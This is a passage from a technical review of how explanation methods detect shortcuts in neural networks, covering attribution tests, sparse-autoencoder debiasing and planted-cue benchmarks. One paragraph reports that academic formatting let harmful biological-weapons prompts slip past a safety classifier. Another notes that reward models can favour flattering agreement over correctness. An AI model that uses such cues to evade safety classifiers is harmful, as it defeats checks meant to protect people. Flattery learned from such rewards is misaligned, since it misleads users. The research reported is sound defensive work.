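Kauffmann and colleagues made both repairs in the unsupervised model so that any classifier built on it would benefit. For CLIP, they removed the response maps in an early layer that reacted most strongly to text. Accuracy on trucks was then 85.2% on the original images and 85.0% with the logo, so the repair removed the logo's effect without reducing accuracy on this task. It might reduce accuracy on tasks that require reading, such as recognising a shop by its sign. The main results cover this repair only for trucks, not for the COVID-19 classifier, where relying on text was most dangerous.

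When each image was blurred before it entered the anomaly detector, D2Neighbors scored 0.94 with the old resizing method and 0.93 with the new one, and PatchCore scored 0.97 and 0.96. Both did better than the versions without the blur, even under the original conditions. Blurring also makes fine defects fainter, so a factory looking for hairline scratches would need to test it on those.

### Question-answering models that ignored the question

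Early evidence in language came from applying attribution to the words of a question. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues studied a network in *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) that answered questions about photographs by choosing among 3,000 common answers, with 61.1% accuracy. They used Integrated Gradients with the same photograph and an empty question as the baseline, so the attributions covered only the words.

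The network correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were. Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high attributions, while "symmetrical" had a low one. The researchers confirmed that words with low attributions had little effect on the answer by changing them. The network still answered "very" when asked how spherical the bricks were or how fast they were speaking.

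They then measured how common the problem was. When they replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun, such as "childhood" or "copyrights", the network gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally got right. When they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, it kept more than half of its original accuracy. Only part of that depended on the word "color", because the network kept 44.3% of its original accuracy with no question at all. Much of its success came from the photograph and from having learned which answers are common.

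The most useful test for judging attribution was to put a harmless phrase in front of each question, built either from words with high attributions ("in not a lot of words") or from words with low ones ("answer this"). Single high-attribution phrases lowered accuracy to between 31.7% and 35.5%, while single low-attribution phrases lowered it to between 49.8% and 55.7%. When a question counted as failed if any of three phrases led to a wrong answer, accuracy was 19% with high-attribution phrases and 46.9% with low-attribution ones. The attributions had therefore identified words that had more influence on the answers.

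The same approach exposed a different fault in Neural Programmer, a system that answered questions about tables by choosing a sequence of operations. When asked which nation had earned the most gold medals, it chose the operation "first", which returns the top row. The answer was right only because the table listed nations in order of rank. Its accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23% on altered versions of the tables, and to 3.3% when uninformative phrases were added to the questions. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) used attributions in the same way to write misleading questions for systems that describe photographs to blind people.

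Today's language models are far more capable than these networks, but the altered trolley problem that SPEX investigated shows that familiar wording could still influence a 2024 model more than the actual question did.

### Cues that no single word carries

Some shortcuts depend on a topic instead of particular words. *CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier built on Meta's language model LLaMA 2 that had learned from business reviews to associate food with positive opinions. In the paper's illustration, the classifier labels a complaint about soggy breading and dry meat as positive. A heatmap might highlight "breading" in this review and "lasagna" in another, and the developer would have to notice that both words relate to food.

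To find such topics, Kocak and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label each review with a concept, then ranked the concepts by their mutual information with the positive or negative label. To repair the model, they trained a small network to remove the concept from the representation while keeping enough information to reconstruct the rest. This raised the F1 score by about 10 points on film reviews and 2 on business reviews. They caution that a link between a concept and the label can be worth keeping. For example, most of the film reviews that GPT-4o labelled as humorous were positive, and humour may be a real sign of a favourable opinion.

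To find out which concepts the model itself uses, researchers have turned to attributing predictions to features inside the model.

### What a sparse autoencoder is

Single neurons make poor units of explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons, by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that tries to recover these directions. For an activation x, a list of numbers from one layer of the model, its basic form, as Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) set it out in *AdaptiveK*, computes

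z = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c) and x̂ = W₂z + b.

The list z is much longer than x, and each of its entries is an internal feature. The columns of W₂ are the directions of those features, and b and c are learned constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term makes the reconstruction x̂ close to the original activation. The second, the sum of the entries of z, pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each activation then becomes a combination of a few features. A person can try to name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. Unlike concept activation vectors, this method doesn't require choosing a concept in advance.

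*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to remove a shortcut with these features. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses in short professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset, using representations from Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. Two of the four groups, female professors and male nurses, were therefore empty, as in the worst of the COVID-19 datasets, and gender predicted the training labels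 as well as profession did.

Their method, SHIFT, starts by measuring how much each internal feature affects the classifier. The effect of a feature a on an input x is

m(x with a set to 0) − m(x),

where m is the classifier's error on the correct label. Running the model once for every feature would take too long, so they estimated all the effects with a version of Integrated Gradients that starts from zero activation and uses ten points. They kept the 67 features with the largest effects. A person then looked at the texts that activated each one and at the words it made more or less likely, and judged whether it was relevant to profession. They judged 55 to be irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and set these to zero.

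Marks and colleagues tested the result on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, agreement with gender is the share of people for whom the classifier's answer matched the gender stereotype, so 50% means the answers no longer track gender.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
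| 55 features removed by a person | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using the balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing the features repaired most of the damage without any labelled example of a male nurse or a female professor. Retraining on the original biased data didn't bring the shortcut back. Removing the features the person chose worked as well on average as removing features selected automatically using the balanced labels, and better in the worst group. The researchers could not interpret neurons well enough to choose any by hand, and even automatic selection of neurons removed only part of the reliance on gender.

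Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works even when its user doesn't know the unwanted signal in advance. Their experiment doesn't quite test this, because they built the dataset around gender and knew what to look for. A stricter test would give the 67 features to someone who had not seen how the biographies were selected.

A post on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, raises a different objection. Ten of the 55 features came from the layer where the model first converts words into numbers, before combining them. Removing just these ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group, close to the result for removing all 55. Removing just the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

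The shortcut therefore consisted mostly of words such as "she" and "Mr". Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training data, without using a sparse autoencoder, gave a classifier with 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% in the worst group, slightly above SHIFT with retraining. That classifier used an earlier layer than Marks and colleagues had used, and accuracy on their layer was 86.5%. The post concludes that the task is too easy to show what SHIFT can do, not that SHIFT is a bad method. Deleting words requires knowing that gender is the problem and which words reveal it.

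### The spurious correlation removal score

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned this experiment into a test of sparse autoencoders. Their spurious correlation removal score is

S = (A₁ − A₀) / (A* − A₀),

where A₀ is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, A₁ its accuracy after the removal of some features, and A* the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended label. A score of 0 means that the removal recovered none of the lost accuracy, and 1 means that it recovered all of it. The figures from Marks and colleagues would give (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

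The test has to run without a person, so it selects features automatically. It trains a second classifier to predict the unwanted label, such as gender, and gives each feature the score

(d · P) × (mean activation with the label − mean activation without it),

where d is the feature's direction and P contains the second classifier's weights. The score is large for a feature that is more active when the label applies and that also moves the classifier's output. The software removes the N features with the largest scores. In another version, closer to the original, features come from the biased classifier and a language model stands in for the human judge. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores with and without the judge's filtering had a correlation of 0.81. They used the biographies and a set of Amazon reviews, in which the product category and the customer's rating play the roles of profession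 and gender.

The score became a standard measure as part of *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, and researchers were still using it in November 2026, for example in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026). Typical results are much lower than 0.86. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) obtained scores between 0.08 and 0.33 for two language models, which means that at least two thirds of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation was not recovered. Marks and colleagues used a set of sparse autoencoders covering every layer, which is a stronger tool than a single one on one layer, and this may explain some of the difference.

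The score also has problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested it on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, so the test could include a perfect autoencoder with the true directions and activations for the 4,096 most common features. With ten features removed, the perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. The rank correlation between the score and how well an autoencoder had recovered the true directions was 0.65 when the test removed ten features, but −0.64 when it removed 500. One possible reason is that a good autoencoder needs few features to represent the unwanted cue, so removing hundreds mostly deletes useful ones.

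On a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, the score sometimes fell as an autoencoder's training progressed, even with ten features removed. Karvonen and colleagues had reported that it rose on average and treated this as evidence that the measure was sound. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the measure. This criticism of a method for ranking autoencoders doesn't cast doubt on the repair of the profession classifier, which Marks and colleagues measured directly by the classifier's accuracy in each group.

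### How far to trust the features

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 casts doubt on three assumptions a developer makes when removing a feature labelled "female": that the feature exists in the model, that the label is right, and that no other feature carries the same information.

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can find different features, which suggests that they don't simply uncover a fixed set. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of features recurred when training started from different random numbers. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) report in *AudioSAE* that over 50% recurred in two speech models, but they counted two features as the same if they were active on the same inputs, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Chanin also cites Korznikov and colleagues, who found that autoencoders with random features matched trained ones on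 several standard tests, including how well a language model could describe the features. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs because the two often occur together. A feature for words starting with S, for example, may end up covering only the short ones. In the same way, a feature for female nurses could absorb part of a general feature for women. The general feature might then stay inactive on biographies of nurses, and removing it would leave the shortcut in place. The researchers reduced absorption by replacing random words with dots during training, which breaks up common combinations. In the speech models, Aparin and colleagues had to remove between 19% and 27% of all features to erase a concept,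 because the information was spread across so many of them.

Removing a feature can itself mislead. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, point out that an autoencoder never reconstructs an activation perfectly. Replacing the activation h with an edited reconstruction also deletes whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, and the developer may mistake the effect of that loss for the effect of the feature. The remedy is to change only the part that belongs to the feature,

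h′ = h + D(z′ − z),

where z and z′ are the feature activations before and after the edit and D contains the directions. Even then, an edit can change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Conversely, removing a feature that the model does use may have no effect if another route carries the same information, just as occlusion gives 0 to both cues in the capped sum.

For a shortcut that the developer can already name, simpler methods often work better than autoencoder features. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a test of steering a language model's replies into a chosen language. Adding the average difference between two languages' activations scored 84.5, while the same approach with autoencoder features scored 42.3, though the two methods used different layers. Classifiers trained directly on activations also generalize better to new kinds of data than those trained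 on autoencoder features, as Narayanaswamy and colleagues confirmed for both language models they tested. Their training method closed only part of the gap.

The case for sparse autoencoders is strongest when nobody knows what to look for, because they provide a list of candidate features to inspect. They have also had practical successes. Aparin and colleagues adjusted a set of features in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. This reduced its false detections of speech in speech-free recordings by 70%, with almost no loss of accuracy on real speech.

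### Academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness

Researchers at Anthropic came closer to finding an unknown shortcut in a safety-relevant system. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained a classifier on autoencoder features to detect prompts related to biological weapons. According to Aparin and colleagues' account of the work, one feature responded to academic formatting and made the classifier more likely to label a prompt harmless. The researchers could exploit this to get harmful prompts past the classifier.

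Unlike in the gender experiment, nobody had planted the cue, and the researchers confirmed it by changing prompts as well as reading the feature's label. Repairing it was harder because removing the feature made the classifier less accurate. Removing any cue that predicts the label in the available data would be expected to have this effect. A test on data where formatting and harmfulness are unrelated would show whether the removal was worthwhile. Bricken and colleagues present the work as preliminary, like results shared at a lab meeting.

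Shortcuts in reward models could have wider effects. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, so a cue that it wrongly favours can affect everything the language model later writes. For example, it might reward agreement with the user instead of correctness. The Alignment Forum post proposes using SHIFT to find and remove such features but, according to the post, no known study had tried to separate agreement from correctness in this way. Doing so would be a much harder test than the biographies, because no list of words to delete distinguishes a correct answer from one that merely flatters the user.

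## Experiments with planted shortcuts, and theoretical limits

Experiments with planted shortcuts can show how often explanations miss a shortcut, which case reports can't. Experimenters add a cue, such as a hospital tag, to the training examples of one class, train a network and verify that it relies on the cue. They then test whether an explanation reveals the cue, and whether it avoids flagging the cue in a clean network that doesn't rely on it. Without the second test, a method that highlighted the tag in every network would look perfect.

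### Verifying that the network relies on the cue

Networks can rely on a planted cue to different degrees. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and varied the share of training birds whose background did not match their habitat. When the share was 50%, a ResNet-18 recognised 84% of waterbirds on land. This fell to 74% when the share was 25%, 46% when it was 5% and 22% when it was zero. Even the network trained without mismatched backgrounds used some information from the bird, so a heatmap that highlighted both bird and background could be faithful.

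A planted cue should also resemble one that could occur naturally. One earlier experiment inserted the word "text" into positive film reviews and "video" into negative ones. The resulting sentences are ungrammatical, and anyone who reads a few will notice the cue without an explanation. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) instead deleted every negative review containing the word "movie", so that the word predicted a positive label. They trained BERT, a pretrained language network, on the remaining reviews. Its accuracy on test sentences containing "movie" was 47.5%, about the same as guessing.

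Fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contained the word. A developer who reads the heatmaps for 20 randomly chosen sentences has at best an even chance of seeing the cue at all, and would need to read about 90 for a 95% chance. Idahl and colleagues point out that many experiments show people only examples that contain the cue, which makes explanations look more useful than they would be in practice.

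### Four kinds of fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested fifteen attribution methods on four kinds of fault in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. To plant a shortcut, the first kind of fault, they put all the birds in a dataset in front of sky and all the dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network could classify 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them, which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut.

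They compared each heatmap with a reference that highlighted the whole background and nothing else, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, variants of SmoothGrad that use the square or the variance of the gradients, scored below 0.08, perhaps because they concentrate the heatmap on a few pixels. With a more lenient reference, which weighted the background by the network's heatmap for the same background without an animal, all fifteen methods scored at least 0.78. Most of the methods therefore exposed the shortcut, at least to experimenters who knew to check the background.

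For the second fault, wrong labels, Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10% of the training images. They then compared heatmaps of the same image from two networks, one trained with the image's correct label and the other with its wrong label. The heatmaps had a similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, so they would not help a developer find the mislabelled images. This is unsurprising, since a bird occupies the same pixels whatever its label. Influence functions suit this fault better because they score training examples directly.

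For the third fault, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down. This made the network's answers meaningless, so a faithful heatmap should have changed. But the heatmaps of several methods, including Guided Backpropagation, PatternNet and certain variants of LRP, hardly responded to changes in the higher layers. These methods pass a signal back through the network and add up mostly positive contributions at each layer, which gradually erases information about where the signal started. Suppose each layer turns a signal (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). After four layers, a signal that started as (1, 0) is (41, 40), and one that started as (0, 1) is (40, 41). A heatmap with this defect can highlight a hospital tag even if the higher layers discard the information about it.

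The last fault was an unsuitable input, such as a picture of clothing given to a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. With Integrated Gradients, the digit network's heatmaps had a similarity of 0.69 to those of a network trained on clothing, but the rank correlation between their pixel scores was very close to zero. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of 0 in any network, so both heatmaps show the outline of the garment. Two heatmaps can therefore look alike even when their pixel rankings differ greatly. The faulty networks gave wrong answers, and 54 people who judged such networks using heatmaps relied mainly on the predicted labels.

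### The 2022 study of unknown shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied shortcuts that the user doesn't suspect. Their networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. In each training set, they gave the images of one class a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. For bone age, the class was "pre-puberty".

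To check whether a network relied on a cue, they took images that lacked the cue and that the network assigned to a class other than the cue's. They added the cue and measured the share of images that the network then assigned to the cue's class. For example, if adding the tag moves 90 out of 100 hand X-rays to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. They counted a network as relying on a cue if this score was above 0.85, and as clean if it was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

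They tested four attribution methods using SSIM, and counted values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for bone age. In each row, "shortcut network" means the network that relies on the cue named at the start.

| Heatmaps compared | Desired result | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
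| Tag: shortcut network and the tag's true location | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: shortcut and clean networks, images without the tag | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: shortcut and clean networks, images with the tag | Low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: clean network and the tag's true location | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: shortcut network and the blur's true location | High | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
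| Blur: shortcut and clean networks, images without the blur | Low | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: shortcut and clean networks, images with the blur | Low | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The heatmaps located the tag in images that contained it, but they failed on the blur even in images that had it. A developer looking at those images would have had little reason to suspect the background. The size of the failure is less certain, because an appendix to the study lists similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison.

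False alarms are just as damaging. Heatmaps from clean networks also highlighted the tag, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61 for bone age and 0.73 to 0.81 for dog breeds. With plain gradients, heatmaps from the clean dog networks matched the tag's location slightly better (0.76) than those from the networks that relied on it (0.71). Some of these heatmaps may be faithful, because a network that reacts to the tag without changing its answer still counts as clean. But a developer couldn't tell from these heatmaps whether a highlighted tag affected the network's answer.

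Adebayo and colleagues used the comparison on images without the cue to represent a user who doesn't know about it, and they conclude that the heatmaps give no reliable warning. Their numbers for this comparison are the hardest to interpret. For the tag, Integrated Gradients scored 0.35, which is only weak similarity by their own standard, so the two networks' heatmaps did differ. But two clean networks that started from different random weights would also give somewhat different heatmaps, and the 0.35 means little without a score for such a pair. A developer with only one network also has no second set of heatmaps to compare.

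The comparison also assumes that someone who doesn't know about the tag never sees a tagged image. In this experiment every pre-puberty training image had the tag, so a developer looking through that class's heatmaps would have seen it at once. Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered the copyright tag on horse photographs in much this way. The study's pessimistic conclusion is therefore better supported for the blur, and for cues as rare as the word "movie", than for a conspicuous tag on every image of a class.

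### Concepts and training examples in the same study

When the user tested the right concept, concept activation vectors revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes, though not on the blur, and were less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. But when Adebayo and colleagues tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the clean networks and those that relied on a cue. A developer who saw only those scores would have had no reason to test for a tag.

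The ACE method is meant to avoid this dependence on the user by cutting images into segments and treating them as candidate concepts. In the researchers' test, the tag became a separate segment in only 25% of images, and the segmentation was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. ACE can't test a cue that it hasn't separated from the rest of the image.

Influence functions had a similar limitation. For a test image with the tag, the most influential training images also tended to have it, but the user had to choose such a test image and notice the shared tag. The faulty networks even scored better on a standard quality measure, which counts how many of the most influential training images share the test image's class. When every tagged image is "pre-puberty", a network that matches tags will score well on this measure.

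They therefore give advice only on confirming that a network relies on a visible cue. A developer should take images that contain the cue and explain the network's score for the class that the cue accompanied in training.

### Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the measures in this study were too hard to interpret to support its conclusion. They made ideal heatmaps that highlighted a planted stripe perfectly, and useless ones of random noise. Compared with the stripe's true location, the ideal heatmaps had a similarity of 1.000 and the noise 0.965. On images without the cue, the ideal heatmaps scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996. A measure that barely separates a perfect explanation from noise can't be used to show that real explanations fail. Similarities between heatmaps are also in different units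 from scores for concepts or training examples, so they can't be used to decide which kind of explanation is best.

Their alternative replaces the user with a classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to predict which kind a single explanation came from. Its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 50% is equivalent to guessing.

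The idea comes from information theory. For an ideal classifier, the average error, measured in bits, would be

1 − D(P, Q),

where P and Q are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of network and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. D is 0 if the distributions are identical, which leaves the classifier one full bit of uncertainty, and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers are rarely good enough for this formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

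They used two collections of simple computer-generated images, one of flat shapes and one of three-dimensional scenes. The heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients.

| Planted cue | Flat shapes: heatmaps | Flat shapes: training examples | Flat shapes: concepts | 3D scenes: heatmaps | 3D scenes: training examples | 3D scenes: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square in a corner | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
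| Vertical stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| Noise over the whole image | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

Every score was above 50%. In the 3D scenes, the heatmaps identified the faulty networks at least 98% of the time, even for images that lacked the cue and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that a person would see nothing unusual in these heatmaps.

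The reply is a sound criticism of the measures and shows that explanations can contain traces of a shortcut that people overlook, but it doesn't show that anyone can use those traces to find an unknown shortcut. The classifier learned from 140 networks already sorted by whether they relied on the cue being tested, so the cue was unknown only to an imagined user. A developer who could produce such a collection would already know what to look for. The classifier might also have detected some other effect of training on altered images. Training it on squares and stripes and then testing it on noise would be a much better test of whether it can detect shortcuts in general.

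### Planted words

A shortcut in text has a definite position, so experimenters can check directly whether an explanation ranks the shortcut's words above the others. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added artificial words to film reviews and to online comments labelled as toxic or not. In the first and simplest version, a single word determined the label. In the second, that word counted only if another artificial word was also present. In the third, the order of two words determined the label. The last two versions imitate real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where the number 3 means little by itself.

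The altered examples made each dataset 20% larger. Networks trained on the enlarged datasets averaged 99.9% accuracy on test examples where only the planted words indicated the label, while networks trained on the original data scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell by at most 0.6 points on average, so the usual test would not have revealed the problem.

The researchers measured precision (the share of the top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut) and how far down the ranking a reader must go to find the whole shortcut. If a two-word shortcut ranks first and ninth, precision over the top two words is 50% and the reader must go through nine words. Some of the most popular versions of gradient-based methods and LIME did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT. Details such as the baseline, or whether the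 method explains the probability or the raw score behind it, could change the result considerably.

The choice of method also matters on real sentences. In one film review, the name "Eastwood" had the highest score of any word under one gradient method, a middling score under Integrated Gradients and the lowest under both LIME and gradient × input. A developer who suspects that a network relies on actors' names could find evidence for or against it, depending on the method. Bastings and colleagues recommend planting the suspected type of shortcut in the developer's own data and choosing the method that best detects it. The developer doesn't need to know the exact words involved, but this helps only if they can guess the type of shortcut.

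### Coughs in happy speech

Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, planted a shortcut in an emotion classifier built on the pretrained speech model wav2vec 2.0 by adding a cough at a random point in every "happy" recording. The AUC for recognising happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943, which a developer could easily have mistaken for a real improvement.

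The explanation method divides a recording into segments of a tenth of a second, silences random stretches and runs the classifier on about 3,000 altered copies. It then fits a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to predict the classifier's output from which segments are silenced. The segments with the highest importance scores in the forest form the explanation. These scores located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92. On separate tasks with known answers, the random forest also did better than linear methods such as LIME, probably because it can represent interactions between segments.

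Bolaños and colleagues conclude that these explanations would expose the problem to a developer who didn't know about it. This is plausible for a cough, which is easy to hear and should not be the main sign of happiness. But in their example recording, the clean classifier's explanation also gave the cough some weight, though less than it gave the word "great". The researchers think the cough did slightly affect this classifier, because its training data contained few coughs. The figure of 0.92 would be more informative if they had also reported how well the clean classifier's explanations located the coughs.

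### Deletion as a check

When there is no planted cue, researchers often check an explanation by deleting the features it ranks highest and measuring how far the score falls. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can go wrong for a network that detects security flaws in program code. Deleting the 20% of words that plain gradients ranked highest lowered the score by 72.33%, and deleting those chosen by Integrated Gradients lowered it by 72.39%, but deleting 20% at random lowered it by 88.13%.

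A random choice can't be the best explanation. Code with a fifth of its words missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the score can fall sharply whether or not the missing words mattered. The audio study found a similar conflict in a task where the network counted drum beats. KernelSHAP was the best method when judged by deletion but the worst when judged against the known positions of the beats.

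He and colleagues propose planting a cue gradually instead. They train a network on images with a small added pattern, save copies of the network during training, and measure how strongly each copy responds to the pattern. A faithful explanation should highlight more of the pattern as the response grows. In one example with ResNet-18, the correlation between highlighting and response was 0.979 for plain gradients and 0.607 for LIME. The test doesn't require deleting any part of the image, and its inputs are familiar to the network, which was trained on images with the pattern. However, the result applies to that pattern, and a method might do worse on a cue that is diffuse or hard to see.

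### Newer architectures and deletion inside the network

Vision transformers, which divide an image into tiles and exchange information between them, have replaced convolutional networks in many applications, but they also learn shortcuts. Le and colleagues trained both kinds of network on skin photographs in which coloured patches appeared beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. They then inserted coloured patches into malignant test images. Worst-group accuracy was between 22% and 42% for three convolutional networks, and 16% and 12% for two transformers.

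They also looked for neurons specific to the shortcut by measuring how much of each neuron's Grad-CAM heatmap fell on the coloured patch. For some neurons in a ResNet-18, over 70% of the highlighted area was on the patch. Disconnecting these neurons raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch from 37% to only 40%, because other neurons responded to both the patch and the lesion. In the transformers, it was harder to identify a clear set of neurons that encoded only the shortcut. An explanation that lists a few suspicious neurons may therefore be faithful but leave out most of the shortcut.

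Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, examined what happens to a cue as it passes through the layers. They took an image and a matching copy without the cue, such as a bird with and without its water background. At one layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's position with those from the copy, then let the network finish. Their measure is

W = (original score − score after the replacement) / (original score − score of the copy).

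Suppose the original image scores 10 and the copy 4. If a replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 5, W is 5/6, so the replacement has removed most of the cue's effect. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 9, W is 1/6.

In a ResNet-50 and a transformer, W fell to a low value and stayed there in 86% to 93% of the cases tested, typically from about 60% of the way through the network. By then the cue's influence had spread to other positions. A developer who blanks out the cue's position in a late layer and sees no change could wrongly conclude that the network ignores the cue. Grad-CAM maps also need careful interpretation, because the method takes its positions from the last convolutional layer.

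The paper's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, refers to cues that the researchers remove partway through the network's computation. Deleting a cue from the image itself is still a valid check as long as the edited image looks natural, because the network processes the new image from the beginning.

### The impossibility theorems

Experiments can test only some methods on some cues, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the change in score from the baseline. Linearity means that if a network adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution is the same as if its function were the whole network. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the family of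 Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP, have both properties.

The theorem concerns questions about how the score responds when a feature changes within some range around its present value. For example, a developer may want to know whether small changes in a marker affect the score at all. Suppose they answer yes or no using a rule that looks only at the attributions. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest probability of being correct across all networks whose score does respond, and its specificity is the lowest across all those whose score doesn't. Ignoring the attributions and answering "yes" with probability p gives a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. No rule based on a complete and linear method can guarantee a higher total.

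Networks with a single input, the strength m of a marker, show why. If the baseline is m = 0 and the image has m = 1, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), regardless of the network's output for values of m in between.

| Network | Marker's attribution | Score if the marker is slightly fainter | Change in score if the marker is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 1 | Falls | −1 |
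| min(1, 2m) | 1 | Stays the same | −1 |
| min(4m, 3 − 2m) | 1 | Rises | −1 |
| min(2m, 2 − 2m) | 0 | Rises | 0 |

The first three networks have the same attribution but respond to a fainter marker in three different ways. The last has an attribution of 0, although a marker at half strength would raise its score from 0 to 1. By linearity, adding a separate function of the lung opacity leaves the marker's attribution unchanged, so the problem also arises in networks with many features. Conversely, two networks can behave identically near the image but have different attributions because they differ at the baseline, far from the image.

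The proof assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes being considered, and that the class of possible networks includes functions that bend in the necessary places. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Linear models don't, and attributions describe them correctly. The theorem covers only the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often trained networks behave like the ones in the table. But Bilodeau and colleagues found that the methods could also fail on average, both in theory for randomly chosen polynomials and in experiments on eight datasets.

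Attributions are still useful for debugging in several ways. A clearly nonzero score from Integrated Gradients shows that the network depends on the marker somewhere between the baseline and the image. In the table, the score also equals the exact effect of removing the marker, which is often what a developer wants to know. This no longer holds when features interact, as in the earlier X-ray models, where the marker always scored 0.5. Plain gradients correctly describe the effect of very small changes to the input. Developers can also use an attribution to choose which cue to test, though the theorem rules out relying on it for the result.

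Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing a model's behavior directly by running it many times. For example, a developer can check whether the model responds to a marker by varying the marker's strength over twenty values and comparing the scores. This is simple and reliable for one specified cue, but takes a lot of computation when there are many candidates.

### Altering a model's explanations without changing its predictions

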